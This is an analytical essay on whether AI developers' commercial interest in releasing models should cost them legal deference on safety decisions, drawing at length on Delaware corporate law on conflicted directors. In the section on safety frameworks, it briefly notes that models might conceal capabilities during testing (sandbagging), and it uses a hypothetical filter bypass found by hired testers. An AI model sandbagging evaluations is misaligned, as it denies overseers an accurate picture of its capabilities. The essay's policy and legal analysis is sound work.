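# Whether commercial conflicts of interest should cost AI developers deference on their safety decisions

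## What is being decided, and what deference would mean

Companies that build the most capable AI models decide for themselves whether a new model is too dangerous to release. Many have published rules for that decision, and several legislatures have written laws around those rules, but the company still makes the decision, and it earns the revenue if the model goes on sale. In US corporate law, courts normally presume that a company's directors acted properly, but they withdraw that presumption when the directors had a personal stake in the decision. People disagree about whether AI developers should likewise lose the benefit of the doubt on safety decisions because of their commercial interest.

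Suppose a developer has a model ready and expects a rival to launch a comparable one within two weeks. The developer's own rules require stronger safeguards before it sells a model that gives "meaningful uplift" to an amateur trying to make a biological weapon. In the company's tests, volunteers who used the model wrote better laboratory plans than those who used a search engine, but nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. The company has built a filter to block dangerous requests. Hired testers needed four days to find a wording that got past it, and engineers then closed that gap. By Friday, staff must decide whether the model meets the "meaningful uplift" threshold and, if so, whether the filter is good enough.

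Staff could honestly answer yes or no on either point, but the company does better financially if the model is below the threshold or the filter suffices, because any other result means delay while customers go to the rival. This financial stake in one answer to a safety question is a commercial conflict. Whether it is also a conflict of interest in the legal sense is a separate and harder question.

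### Safety frameworks and the room they leave

The rules in the example form a safety framework, which is a developer's published account of which dangerous capabilities trigger which precautions. AI companies began publishing these documents voluntarily in September 2023, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Sixteen companies agreed to do so at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and by March 2025 twelve had published one.

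Under a framework of this kind, if a model reaches a stated level of capability, precautions of a stated strength must be in place, and the developer should pause if it cannot achieve them. Applying the framework requires two judgments. The threshold call is whether the model has reached the capability level, and the safeguard call is whether the precautions are good enough to continue training, use or release.

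Developers cannot answer either question by direct measurement, partly because the tests are incomplete. A test records what a model did with particular prompts, tools and effort, and a patient attacker may get more out of the model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' frameworks for the organisation SaferAI and gave five of them zero on whether their testing methods matched what realistic attackers could do. Models might also conceal a capability during testing, which researchers call sandbagging.

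Even a good test requires extrapolation. The volunteers in the example wrote plans, but the danger depends on what people could do with those plans in a laboratory. A release decision also has to account for later changes, since outsiders may build better tools around the same model or find new ways past its filter.

The rules are also often vaguely worded. Stelling and colleagues found that most frameworks defined capability thresholds in phrases like "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. OpenAI was a partial exception, with one threshold for AI self-improvement set at a generation's worth of model progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. No company had set a measurable standard for safeguards, such as a ceiling of 1% on successful jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent). Anthropic's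 standard for one tier of protection required that users be "highly unlikely" to "consistently" extract information that "greatly increases" their ability to cause catastrophe. Two careful people could disagree about whether safeguards that were bypassed in four days met this standard.

Some frameworks include competitors' models in the standard for release. Stelling and colleagues read the third version of Google DeepMind's framework as allowing the company to justify a release on the grounds that it adds little risk to what competitors' models already pose. Under a clause like that, a rival's launch would increase the commercial pressure to release, and could also change whether the framework permits the release.

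The final decision usually rests with senior executives. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues assessed, OpenAI's leaders could accept whatever risk remained after safeguards, although the board could overrule them, and Anthropic left the decision to its chief executive and a designated officer.

The overall scores in this study were low, with a median of 18% and a maximum of 34%, but they deserve some caution. The criteria come from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, the scoring involved judgment, and a company may be more careful in practice than on paper. Stelling and colleagues also accept that loose wording may suit a young field where nobody yet knows which precautions work. The quoted texts are clearly loose even if the scores are unreliable, so someone has to use discretion where the wording leaves a question open.

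### What a reviewer could ask

Stein's *Judicial Review in Public and Private Governance* defines deference by courts as yielding to another's judgment, opinion or chosen action. Scrutiny means inspecting and evaluating. A judge can examine a matter closely and still defer on part of it, so Stein argues that it is a mistake to treat the two as opposite ends of one scale, as people tend to do. The US Supreme Court, for instance, has applied its strictest test to racial classifications in prisons while continuing to respect officials' expertise in running prisons.

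A standard of review sets how much scrutiny and how much deference a reviewer applies. Stein divides what the reviewer may examine into claims of fact, states of mind and actions. In the example, the company makes a claim of fact when it says the model is below the threshold. Whether staff believed this, or talked themselves into it because of the launch date, concerns their state of mind. Releasing the model is an action. A reviewer might trust the company's biologists on what the test results mean and still refuse to take the company's word about its motives. That combination is attractive for technical decisions, but it works only if the motive has not already biased the biologists' interpretation of the results.

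Under deferential review, the reviewer checks only whether the developer decided honestly and on adequate information. The best-known version is the business judgment rule, the presumption in US corporate law that disinterested, informed directors acted properly, so courts do not re-examine the merits of their decisions. Under strict review, the reviewer also checks whether the decision was right, and the developer must show that it was. The two kinds of review would apply to the same Friday decision as follows.

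| Point at issue | Deferential review | Strict review |
|---|---|---|
| Burden | The challenger must show dishonesty or inadequate information. | The developer must show that the decision was sound. |
| Threshold call | Did staff study the results and sincerely conclude that the model was below the threshold? | Do the results support that conclusion, given that nobody tried the plans in a laboratory? |
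| Safeguard call | Did the deciders know about the four-day bypass? | How likely is another bypass, and how much harm could follow? |
| The rival's launch | Did it lead anyone to hide or ignore evidence? | Did it shape the choice of tests, the deadline or the reading of borderline results? |

Enhanced scrutiny, an intermediate standard used by Delaware courts, requires directors to show that their process and their decision were reasonable. In a passage that Stein quotes, the Delaware Supreme Court described the test as whether directors made "a reasonable decision, not a perfect decision". Under that standard, a reviewer could uphold a developer's decision about safeguards even if the reviewer would have decided differently, as long as the decision was reasonable.

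Stricter review changes what the decider must show, but it is not a finding of fault, and the decider may still be able to show it. Under Delaware law, directors who fail the intermediate test for defences against a hostile takeover can still win if they meet the strictest standard, entire fairness, by proving both fair dealing and a fair price. A cleansing procedure, such as approval by fully informed directors who have no stake, can also restore deference. Someone can therefore think that a developer should face stricter review and also that its staff are honest and most of their decisions are correct.

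### Who reviews these calls now

Several kinds of reviewer already exist, and they look at different things. A court may see a developer's decision about a threshold only after someone has been injured and sued for negligence. According to Lawfare, courts draw on precedent and expert scientific opinion, and they often treat violating a relevant safety statute as strong or even conclusive evidence of negligence. The court has to decide whether the developer took reasonable care, which sincerity alone would not establish.

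In California the reviewer is the state's attorney general. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies in full to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company sets and assesses capability thresholds, applies precautions, and reviews whether those precautions are adequate before it deploys a model. Penalties run up to $1 million per violation. Private parties cannot sue over noncompliance, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

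In the European Union, companies that sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI supply their frameworks to a regulator, the EU AI Office. Under the Code's fourth commitment, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk, determine whether a model meets them, and decide whether to proceed. The commitment itself does not cover how closely the regulator should review the basis for that determination.

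From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent third party each year to report whether they have "substantially complied" with the state's act, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). California and New York only require a developer to describe how it uses third parties, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. An auditor checking for substantial compliance might confirm that the company in the example ran its tests and held its meeting, but never decide whether the model was dangerous.

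The public is also an informal reviewer. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model. Readers can judge these as strictly as they like, but companies can redact details to protect trade secrets or security, and nobody has to act on readers' conclusions.

### An unsettled standard

California's provisions on safety frameworks set no standard for judging whether a decision about a threshold or safeguard was correct. The act does include language resembling such a standard in its ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which excuses statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances. A California Assembly analysis lists this exception among the amendments that narrowed the bill.

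The excuse covers a developer's statements but not its decisions, though the two may be hard to separate in practice. Suppose the company in the example publishes a summary saying its model is below the threshold, and the attorney general calls the statement misleading. A court would then have to ask whether the company's belief was reasonable, which comes close to reviewing the threshold decision itself. The California Legislature's text allows this approach but does not require it.

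The duty to comply with one's own framework has a different weakness, because the developer writes the rule. A developer can make the duty almost impossible to violate by promising to "consider" pausing "as appropriate" instead of promising to pause at a measured level of risk. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation under the act "remains legally unclear". Courts have had little occasion to clarify it, since the act took effect only in January 2026 and the attorney general enforces these duties.

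*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, describes California's approach as "trust but verify": companies design their own risk management, and government bodies verify their claims. In November 2026, the report still listed the required level of detail in frameworks among the choices California had to make. (One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, and one of its advisers OpenAI.) The phrase could mean that officials confirm an assessment took place or that they re-examine its conclusion, which is a very different kind of verification.

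### The argument for stricter review

The case for treating developers like conflicted directors has four steps:

1. Developers have a stake in the answer to threshold and safeguard calls.
2. That stake resembles the stakes that cost corporate directors deference.
3. It distorts judgment in practice.
4. An independent check could cure the distortion.

Developers have commercial reasons both to release a model and to hold it back, since a disastrous release could bring lawsuits and drive away customers. Anyone who claims that these interests bias developers towards launching therefore has to show that the incentive to launch is stronger. The argument would be that revenue arrives soon and goes to the company, while the harm is uncertain and falls largely on other people.

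The resemblance to conflicted directors is more contestable. In the standard corporate case, a director gains at the company's expense, for example by selling it overpriced property. A developer that releases a model early may be doing just what its shareholders want. If the law is meant to protect only shareholders, the analogy may fail, however strong the commercial pressure.

Whether a commercial stake distorts developers' safety judgments is an empirical question. A stake is a reason for suspicion, but trained staff with good procedures might resist its influence, and a company's release of a risky model does not by itself show that money distorted its judgment. To answer the question, researchers have to compare what people conclude with and without a stake, or find evidence of commercial pressure in developers' actual decisions.

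Stelling and colleagues point to other high-risk industries, where separating the people who assess risk from those who make decisions helps keep commercial pressure from overriding safety. Their study recorded whether AI companies had documented such arrangements, but did not measure whether they work. A checker may lack access to the model or the expertise to judge it, or may depend on the developer for its fees.

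Some of these steps can hold even if others fail. Courts withdraw deference from self-dealing directors without first requiring proof that the stake changed their minds, so if AI developers resemble those directors closely enough, stricter review could be justified even with little evidence that commercial interests distort safety decisions. Strong evidence of distortion could support new legislation even if the corporate analogy failed. Whether review can correct the bias matters in both cases, because a reviewer who knows much less than the developer may only replace a biased judgment with an uninformed one.

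## How Delaware courts treat conflicted decisions

The comparison between AI developers and conflicted directors comes mainly from the law of Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate. A stockholder who believes directors harmed a company can sue them in the Delaware Court of Chancery, where a judge decides the case without a jury. The loser can appeal to the Delaware Supreme Court. Directors owe a duty of care, which requires them to inform themselves before acting, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to put the company's interests ahead of their own. How closely the judge examines a decision depends mostly on who made it and what they stood to gain.

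### The business judgment rule

Delaware courts start from the business judgment rule, which presumes that directors informed themselves, acted in good faith and honestly believed they were serving the company. The Delaware Supreme Court gave its best-known statement of the rule in *Aronson v. Lewis* (1984). Meyers Parking System had promised Leo Fink, a 75-year-old director who owned 47% of its stock, $150,000 a year, a share of profits and later a consulting fee. A stockholder complained that the pay served no business purpose and that Fink had chosen every member of the board. The court held that these claims did not show that Fink controlled the directors' decision, and that the stockholder had to bring facts to rebut the presumption.

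Plaintiffs can rebut the presumption by showing that directors were grossly negligent in informing themselves. The directors of Trans Union lost the presumption's protection in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) because they had agreed to sell the company after a two-hour meeting, without a valuation study and without reading the merger agreement. The plaintiffs did not have to prove that the directors gained from the sale. Delaware's legislature responded by letting companies exempt directors from damages for breaches of the duty of care. The Delaware Code also protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from officers, employees and carefully chosen outside experts.

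A plaintiff can also rebut the presumption by showing that most of the directors who approved a deal either had an interest in it or were not independent of someone who did, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). The court then applies the entire fairness standard.

### Disabling interests and independence

Under *Aronson*, a director has a disabling interest if he stands on both sides of a deal or expects a personal financial benefit that other stockholders do not share. Suppose a director owns 2% of a company and makes $2 million when an acquisition raises the share price. That profit is not a disabling interest, because every other stockholder gains in proportion. If the seller also pays him a private fee of $2 million, the fee probably is a disabling interest.

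The Delaware Code now defines a "material interest" along the same lines. The benefit can be actual or potential, and avoiding a loss counts. For a director, it must also be large enough that one would reasonably expect it to impair his objectivity, so a judge considers how people in the director's position tend to behave. Benefits that go to the company or to stockholders as a whole do not count, which makes it hard to treat an AI developer's launch revenue as a conflict.

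A director who stands to gain nothing from a decision can still lack independence if he has close enough ties to someone who does. The statute covers family, financial, professional, employment and other relationships. In *Sandys v. Pincus* (2016), the Delaware Supreme Court doubted the independence of a director of Zynga, a games company, because she and her husband co-owned a plane with the company's controlling stockholder. The court reasoned that people seldom share a plane unless they are close friends.

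### Enhanced scrutiny

Directors who fight off a takeover may be protecting the company from a bad offer, or they may be protecting their own jobs. Judges have been unwilling to presume that these directors' motives are good, even though they are not selling the company anything and so are not self-dealing in the usual sense.

The Delaware Supreme Court introduced enhanced scrutiny for such cases in *Unocal v. Mesa Petroleum* (1985). Mesa already owned about 13% of Unocal, an oil company, and offered $54 a share in cash for enough stock to take control. It planned to pay the remaining stockholders in risky bonds, so anyone who held out feared being left with the bonds. Unocal's board responded by offering to buy back stock at $72 a share from everyone except Mesa. The court required the directors to show that they had reasonable grounds, after a good-faith investigation, for seeing a threat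 to the company, and that their response was reasonable in relation to that threat, and it found that they had shown both.

In *Revlon v. MacAndrews & Forbes* (1986), Revlon's directors had stopped resisting a sale and begun choosing a buyer. They favoured Forstmann Little, a buyout firm, over a rival bidder, and gave Forstmann an option to buy two divisions cheaply if the rival won. Forstmann had promised to support the price of notes whose holders were threatening to sue the directors. The court held that once a sale had become inevitable, the directors' job was to get stockholders the best price. It blocked the arrangement because the directors had ended the bidding partly to protect themselves from the noteholders.

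### Entire fairness

Delaware courts apply their strictest standard when a controlling stockholder, or a majority of the board, has a disabling interest in a deal. The defendants normally have to prove that the deal was fair, and *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983) is the leading account of what fairness means.

Signal, a conglomerate, owned 50.5% of UOP and bought out the minority stockholders at $21 a share. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal had used UOP's data to write a study that found any price up to $24 would be a good investment for Signal, but they did not show it to UOP's outside directors. Paying $24 would have lowered Signal's expected return from 15.7% to 15.5% and given the minority over $17 million more. The minority stockholders voted for the deal without knowing about the study, so the court gave their vote no weight.

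The court divided fairness into two parts. Fair dealing covers the timing of the deal, who initiated it, how the parties structured and negotiated it, what they disclosed and how they obtained approval. Fair price covers the deal's economics, including the company's assets, earnings and prospects. Judges consider the two together, so strong evidence on price can make up for a poor process.

An example shows why controllers attract this suspicion. Suppose a stockholder who owns 60% of a company sells it an asset worth $100 million for $130 million, so the company loses $30 million.

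- The controller gains $30 million as the seller, but bears 60% of the company's loss, or $18 million. The net gain is $12 million.
- The minority stockholders bear the other 40% of the loss, or $12 million, and receive nothing in return.

A controller who owns a fraction *a* of the company and overcharges it by *P* gains (1 − *a*)*P* net. A $30 million overcharge would earn the controller $3 million at 90% ownership and $19.5 million at 35%. The temptation to overcharge is therefore greatest for someone who can control a company while owning relatively little of it.

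Some of these deals benefit everyone, so a court that banned them all to avoid the problem would block good deals too. If the asset were worth $150 million to this company because it adjoined one of its factories, a price of $130 million would leave the minority $8 million better off. *The Form and Function of Fairness in Modern Corporate Law* (Korsmo and Myers, 2026) says the original purpose of entire fairness was to sort the beneficial deals from the exploitative ones. Judges knew this was difficult and mistakes in either direction were costly, so they examined a great deal of evidence and accepted any price within a "range of fairness".

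### How controllers could regain deference

In a footnote to *Weinberger*, the Delaware Supreme Court said the result might have been entirely different if UOP had appointed a committee of outside directors to bargain with Signal. Later law on procedures for cleansing conflicted decisions developed largely from that suggestion.

In mergers with a controlling stockholder, approval by an independent committee at first had only a limited effect. In *Kahn v. Lynch* (1994), Alcatel owned 43.3% of Lynch Communication Systems and in practice dominated its board. Alcatel offered to buy the rest, and an independent committee negotiated with it. The court held that approval by such a committee, or by an informed majority of the minority stockholders, would shift the burden of proof to the plaintiff, but the standard would remain entire fairness. The burden did not shift in Alcatel's case because it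 had threatened to make a hostile offer at a lower price if the committee refused, which left the committee with no real power to say no.

In the 60% example, a properly functioning committee would have shifted to the minority the burden of proving that $130 million was unfair. But the Delaware Supreme Court acknowledged in *Americas Mining v. Theriault* (2012) that the burden of proof matters only if the evidence is evenly balanced. A controller who set up a committee and held a vote therefore still faced an expensive trial. Korsmo and Myers report that critics argued this deterred good deals as well as bad ones.

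The court changed course in *Kahn v. M&F Worldwide* (2014), usually known as *MFW*. Ronald Perelman's holding company owned 43% of M&F Worldwide and wanted to buy the rest. It announced at the start that it would proceed only if both an independent committee and a majority of the minority's shares approved. The committee raised the price from $24 to $25 a share, and about 65% of the minority's shares supported the deal. The court applied the business judgment rule. It reasoned that because the committee could reject the offer and the minority stockholders could reject the committee's work, the minority had roughly what they would have had in a negotiation between strangers.

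The court clarified in *Flood v. Synutra* (2018) that both conditions must be in place before the parties begin to bargain over economic terms. Otherwise, a controller could agree to the minority vote late in the negotiations in exchange for a lower price.

*MFW* was about a buyout, and lawyers disagreed about whether other deals with a controller also needed both protections. In *Match Group* (2024), the Delaware Supreme Court held that they did. The case arose when the media company IAC separated from Match, a dating company it controlled. The court also required every committee member to be independent, and one of the three had spent years as IAC's finance chief. After *Match Group*, the 60% holder in the example would have needed a fully independent committee and a minority vote, both promised in advance, to avoid entire fairness.

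### Senate Bill 21

The Delaware legislature relaxed these rules less than a year later through Senate Bill 21, which became law on 25 March 2025. According to the law firm Cooley, many people saw the bill as an effort to win back companies that were considering incorporating elsewhere after recent Delaware rulings.

Under the amended Delaware Code, a court cannot award damages or other relief for breach of fiduciary duty in most controller deals if either a committee or the minority stockholders properly approved the deal. The defendants can also still win by showing that it was fair. A committee's approval counts if it meets these conditions:

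1. The board has expressly given the committee power to negotiate the deal, or oversee the negotiation, and to reject it.
2. The committee has at least two members, and the board has determined that each of them is disinterested.
3. All the members know the material facts, including the controller's interest.
4. A majority of the disinterested members approve or recommend the deal, in good faith and without gross negligence.

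A "going private" deal, in which a controller typically buys out the remaining stockholders, still needs both a committee and a vote. The sale in the 60% example is not such a deal, so two disinterested directors could cleanse it without a vote. For a deal with an ordinary director or officer, approval by the board's disinterested directors is enough. If most of the board has a stake, the company needs a committee of at least two disinterested directors.

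| Point | After *Match Group* | Under Senate Bill 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Protections for a sale by a controller | Committee and minority vote | Committee or minority vote |
| When they must be in place | Before economic bargaining | No such rule; a vote must be a condition of the deal when stockholders receive it |
| Committee members | All independent, in the court's view | At least two, all disinterested in the board's view |
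| Votes needed | Majority of the minority's shares, as in *MFW* | Majority of the votes that disinterested stockholders cast |

The change in the vote count can substantially reduce the number of shares needed for approval. If the minority in the example owns 40 million shares and half of them are voted, slightly more than 10 million are now enough to approve the sale. A majority of all the minority's shares would be more than 20 million.

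The statute also makes a director's independence harder to challenge at companies with stock on a national exchange. If the board determines that a director meets the exchange's criteria for independence from the company and, where relevant, from the controller, courts must presume that the director is disinterested in any deal to which he is not a party. The presumption is "heightened", and a plaintiff can overcome it only with "substantial and particularized facts" showing a material interest or relationship. Showing that a controller nominated or elected the director is not enough.

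Exchange criteria focus mainly on measurable ties, such as recent employment or payments above a fixed amount, and usually look back three years. A former finance chief who left the controller's company seven years ago could meet them. Under the new law, a court might have to presume that a director much like the one who undermined the *Match* committee was disinterested, although the plaintiff could still present details of the director's career.

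Other provisions narrow the definition of a controller and limit controllers' liability. A stockholder who has neither majority voting power nor the right to choose a majority of the board now counts as a controller only if they have at least a third of the votes and managerial authority. Controllers no longer owe damages for breaching the duty of care. This protection applies automatically, whereas directors have it only if the company's charter provides it, according to *A Guide for Boards Evaluating Conflicted Transactions Under the Amended Delaware Law* (2025), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance.

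Despite the bill's protections for conflicted deals, courts can still block takeover defences under enhanced scrutiny, as they could under the earlier law.

### The constitutional challenge

*Rutledge v. Clearway Energy* tested the new law on facts similar to the 60% example. A stockholder alleged that Clearway Energy had overpaid its majority owner for an asset connected with a wind project in Idaho (Ahmad, Bookout and colleagues, *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB21 Provisions Providing Safe Harbors*). *Appellant's Opening Brief*, by the stockholder's lawyers (Varallo, Blumberg and Meyer, 2025), claimed that a committee had approved a price of $107 million and that the company then paid $117 million for reasons the record did not explain. It also said that the committee's own adviser had valued the asset tens of millions of dollars lower. No court had ruled on these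 allegations.

There was no minority vote, so under *Match Group* the stockholder could have expected entire fairness review. His lawyers did not sue at once, because Delaware judges encourage stockholders to request company records first. They settled a dispute over those records six days before Senate Bill 21 was announced. The bill applied to past deals unless a lawsuit was already pending on 17 February 2025, and he had not sued by then.

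The stockholder argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to grant remedies and had cancelled existing claims. On 27 February 2026 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It reasoned that the Court of Chancery would still hear such claims, and that the legislature had changed only the standard of review and the available relief. Richards, Layton & Finger's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of Section 144's Statutory Safe Harbor Procedures* (2026) reports that the court pointed to older laws with similar effects, including the one that lets companies exempt directors from damages for carelessness. Cooley notes that, on the existing claims, the court thought it "highly questionable" that the stockholder had lost a vested right, and held that the law was valid even if he had.

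The ruling settled whether the legislature could make these changes. The judges presumed the statute constitutional unless its invalidity was beyond doubt, and they did not have to decide how well it protected minority stockholders. Further amendments in 2026, described in Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), changed other sections of the corporation law but not the rules on conflicted deals.

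### Whether cleansing is now too easy

Critics can point to several ways the statute gives the controller more freedom than *MFW* did. A controller can start negotiating without promising a vote, see how the committee responds, and seek stockholders' approval only if the committee proves difficult. The board, which may include many of the controller's nominees, decides who is disinterested. Even for buyouts, Open Casebook, a platform for free legal textbooks, calls the new requirements a "watered-down" version of the earlier ones. It also notes that a company can now ask stockholders to ratify a deal after completing it, which weakens the minority's bargaining position. Stockholders who dislike the price may still vote yes if undoing the deal looks worse.

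The bill's defenders emphasise predictability. Klehr Harrison's *Delaware Supreme Court Affirms Validity of Amendments to Section 144* (2026) presents it as a response to the uncertainty that followed *Match Group* and similar decisions. Partners at Morris Nichols, writing in The Corporate Governance Advisor (2025), call the changes the "Balancing Amendments", and Paul, Weiss' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds DGCL 144 Amendments* praises them for giving dealmakers a clear roadmap. All three firms advise companies on such deals, which gives them an incentive to favour the amendments, while the plaintiff's lawyers in *Rutledge* had an incentive to oppose them.

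The cost of the old rule is a better defence of the legislature's decision to accept one protection instead of two than predictability alone, because *Match Group* had also given controllers a clear rule, which was to use both protections or prove fairness. A minority vote takes time and lets investors hold out for more money, and a company may need many smaller contracts with its controller. Entire fairness also depends on detailed facts, so judges can seldom dismiss a case early, and defendants may pay to settle a claim over a fair deal. In the version of the example where the asset is worth $150 million to the company, these costs might lead the controller to sell the asset to someone else, and the minority would lose its $8 million gain.

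Both sides can accept that some deals will go wrong under either rule. They disagree about how often a committee acting alone will stop a bad deal, which depends on how hard committees bargain in practice.

### Winning under entire fairness

A controller who skips the cleansing procedures still has a reasonable chance of winning. Tesla bought SolarCity, a solar-panel company, in 2016, when Elon Musk was a large stockholder in both. Tesla's board did not form an independent committee, and Musk involved himself in the process. The Court of Chancery criticised these flaws in 2022 but found that Tesla had paid a fair price, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed in 2023. Korsmo and Myers say the trial judge relied on a comparison with market prices, and worry that almost any deal above the market price could now pass.

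*BGC Partners* (2022) had the same structure as the 60% example. Cantor Fitzgerald, a financial firm run by Howard Lutnick, sold a property-finance business for $875 million to a company it controlled. The Court of Chancery applied entire fairness and found for the defendants. In *Trados* (2013), the directors had approved a sale that paid nothing to ordinary stockholders and had not followed a fair process. They still won, because they proved that the ordinary stock had been worth nothing before the sale.

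Defendants sometimes lose badly. In the *Americas Mining* case, a controller sold a mining company to another company it controlled, at a price a committee had approved. The courts found that the buyer had paid far too much and awarded more than $2 billion, including interest. In 2024 the Court of Chancery cancelled Elon Musk's $56 billion pay package at Tesla after finding it unfair, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed that decision in December 2025 on grounds other than fairness.

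Korsmo and Myers argue that this leniency made sense when entire fairness was the only way to sort good deals from bad ones. Controllers can now avoid the test by using a committee or a vote, so a strict test would no longer block good deals. They think the test should now serve mainly to deter controllers from skipping those procedures, which some have openly declined to use. They propose that courts presume a deal unfair if the controller skipped the procedures, require proof of both fair dealing and fair price, stop accepting a wide range of prices as fair, and impose stronger remedies.

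In the 60% example, suppose a tough committee would cut the price from $130 million to $105 million, reducing the controller's net gain from $12 million to $2 million. Without a committee, the controller expects to spend $1 million defending a lawsuit and, if it loses, to repay the $30 million. Repayment only cancels the original gain, so the controller does better to skip the committee unless its chance of losing is above 75%. If courts ordered double repayment, that threshold would fall to 37.5%.

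Senate Bill 21 changes the controller's calculation by making cleansing cheaper. If a weaker committee would settle for $115 million, the controller would keep $6 million and would choose the committee once the chance of losing in court passed about 42%. More controllers would then use committees, but minority shareholders would lose $6 million on the deal rather than the $2 million they would lose with the tougher one.

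## Whether commercial pressure counts as a conflict in law

Launch revenue goes to the company, not to its directors, so it falls outside Delaware's definition of a material interest. Directors of an ordinary corporation are also supposed to pursue that revenue. Critics who reject the comparison between AI developers and conflicted directors can therefore argue that wanting to launch quickly is a form of loyalty to stockholders and gives judges no reason to withdraw deference.

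This objection applies even if the launch is dangerous. Directors might badly underestimate a risk to the public because they want the revenue, and still have no conflict of interest as Delaware judges use the term.

### Meta and harm to the wider economy

James McRitchie, a Meta stockholder, tried to overcome this objection in court. He argued that most of Meta's stockholders also own shares in many other companies, so they lose money if Meta's products damage the rest of the economy. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, held $67.6 billion of Meta stock and controlled a majority of the votes. The company's guidelines also required outside directors to own at least $750,000 of its stock. McRitchie claimed that, because of these holdings, the directors had a conflict and should have to prove that their decisions were entirely fair.

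Suppose a decision adds $1 billion to Meta's value and costs other companies $3 billion. An investor who owns 1% of every company loses $20 million overall. Zuckerberg owned 13.6% of Meta, so his stake would gain $136 million.

Vice Chancellor Travis Laster dismissed *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* in 2024. At that stage he had to assume that McRitchie's allegations were true, including that Meta took no action after its own research linked Instagram to teenagers' mental health problems. He held that directors owe duties to stockholders as investors in the company they direct, whatever else those stockholders own. Directors who held a lot of Meta stock therefore had no conflict.

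Laster also thought Delaware was badly placed to solve the problem. Companies can incorporate in any state, so those that disliked a strict Delaware rule on social harm could leave. He called state corporate law a "poor vehicle for addressing externalities", the harms a business imposes on others, and pointed to regulation as the better tool. McRitchie spoke for people who owned Meta stock, but members of the public whom an AI model might harm usually own no stock in the developer, so their claim on its directors would be weaker still.

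Laster did accept that McRitchie would have had a valid claim if Meta's directors had owed duties to diversified investors. Whether a financial interest is a conflict therefore depends on whose interests the directors must serve, and a company can change that in its charter. For example, section 141(a) of Delaware's corporation law allows a charter to alter the board's powers and duties.

### Benefits that other stockholders do not share

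Money from a launch could create a conflict even at an ordinary corporation if it goes to the decision-makers and not to stockholders in general. The Delaware Supreme Court, in *Gregory B. Maffei v. Dennis Palkon* (2025), explained when such a benefit matters.

Tripadvisor and its parent company planned to move their legal home from Delaware to Nevada. Gregory Maffei controlled both companies, and the plan would have failed without his votes. Board papers listed greater protection from personal liability as one advantage of the move. Two stockholders argued that Maffei and the directors would gain this protection at other investors' expense. The Court of Chancery let their claim proceed under the entire fairness standard, but the Delaware Supreme Court reversed and applied the business judgment rule.

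The Delaware Supreme Court held that an unshared benefit must be material. For a director, that means large enough, given her finances, to make it improbable that she could do her duty without being influenced by it. The court also gave heavy weight to timing, because the stockholders had not identified any existing legal claim that the move would weaken or any particular deal that Maffei planned to make afterwards. It compared the protection to directors' liability insurance, which almost all boards buy and no one treats as self-dealing.

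If an executive owns $50 million of an AI developer's stock and a launch raises the share price by 2%, she gains $1 million, and other stockholders gain in proportion to their holdings. They would not share in a $1 million bonus paid to her for launching before the end of the quarter, so a judge would ask whether the bonus was large enough to sway someone with $50 million in stock. It might not be, although the same bonus could easily sway a colleague with few other assets. Laster notes that courts can review officers' decisions under the same standards as directors' decisions, which matters because executives usually decide on releases.

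The court's reasoning about timing could also apply to changes in a safety framework. An executive who loosens a capability threshold a week before her bonus depends on the result gains an immediate and specific benefit, while one who loosens it years before any model approaches it gains little that anyone can identify.

Conflicts of this kind are fairly easy to remove, since the company could cancel the bonus or give the decision to someone who would not receive one. But it would still lose customers if it delayed the launch, so most of the commercial pressure would remain.

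### Public benefit corporations

OpenAI's for-profit company and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code therefore requires their directors to balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors of a conventional corporation can consider outsiders only where doing so also advances stockholders' financial interests, according to Cooley (2026).

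Under Section 365(c) of the Delaware Code, owning stock does not by itself create a conflict in a balancing decision, unless it would also create one at an ordinary corporation. This largely rules out an argument that might follow from Laster's reasoning, that this broader duty turns stock ownership into a conflict because a director with stock has a personal interest in one side of the balance. The executive with $50 million in stock could therefore weigh launch revenue against public danger and still count as disinterested.

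The law also protects directors who balance these interests badly. Under section 365(b), they satisfy their duties to the company and its stockholders if their decision is informed, disinterested and not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The directors of the developer with two weeks until its rival's launch would probably meet this standard if they studied the test results and then released the model, even knowing that testers had bypassed the filter in four days. If they had no conflict, even a failure to balance would not normally count as bad faith or disloyalty, so a charter could still exempt them from damages.

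Few people can sue to enforce the balancing duty. Section 367 requires plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the company's shares together. If the company is listed on a national exchange, they need the lesser of 2% or $2 million of stock. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a coalition that had opposed OpenAI's original plans, valued a 26% stake in the company at about $130 billion. At that valuation, 2% would be worth about $10 billion. A stock market listing would reduce the requirement to $2 million.

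Directors must consider outsiders' interests, but only investors can sue them under these provisions for failing to do so. Under Section 365(b), directors owe no duty to anyone merely because that person has an interest in the public benefit or is affected by the company's conduct. Someone hurt by an AI model would have to sue under another area of law, such as negligence.

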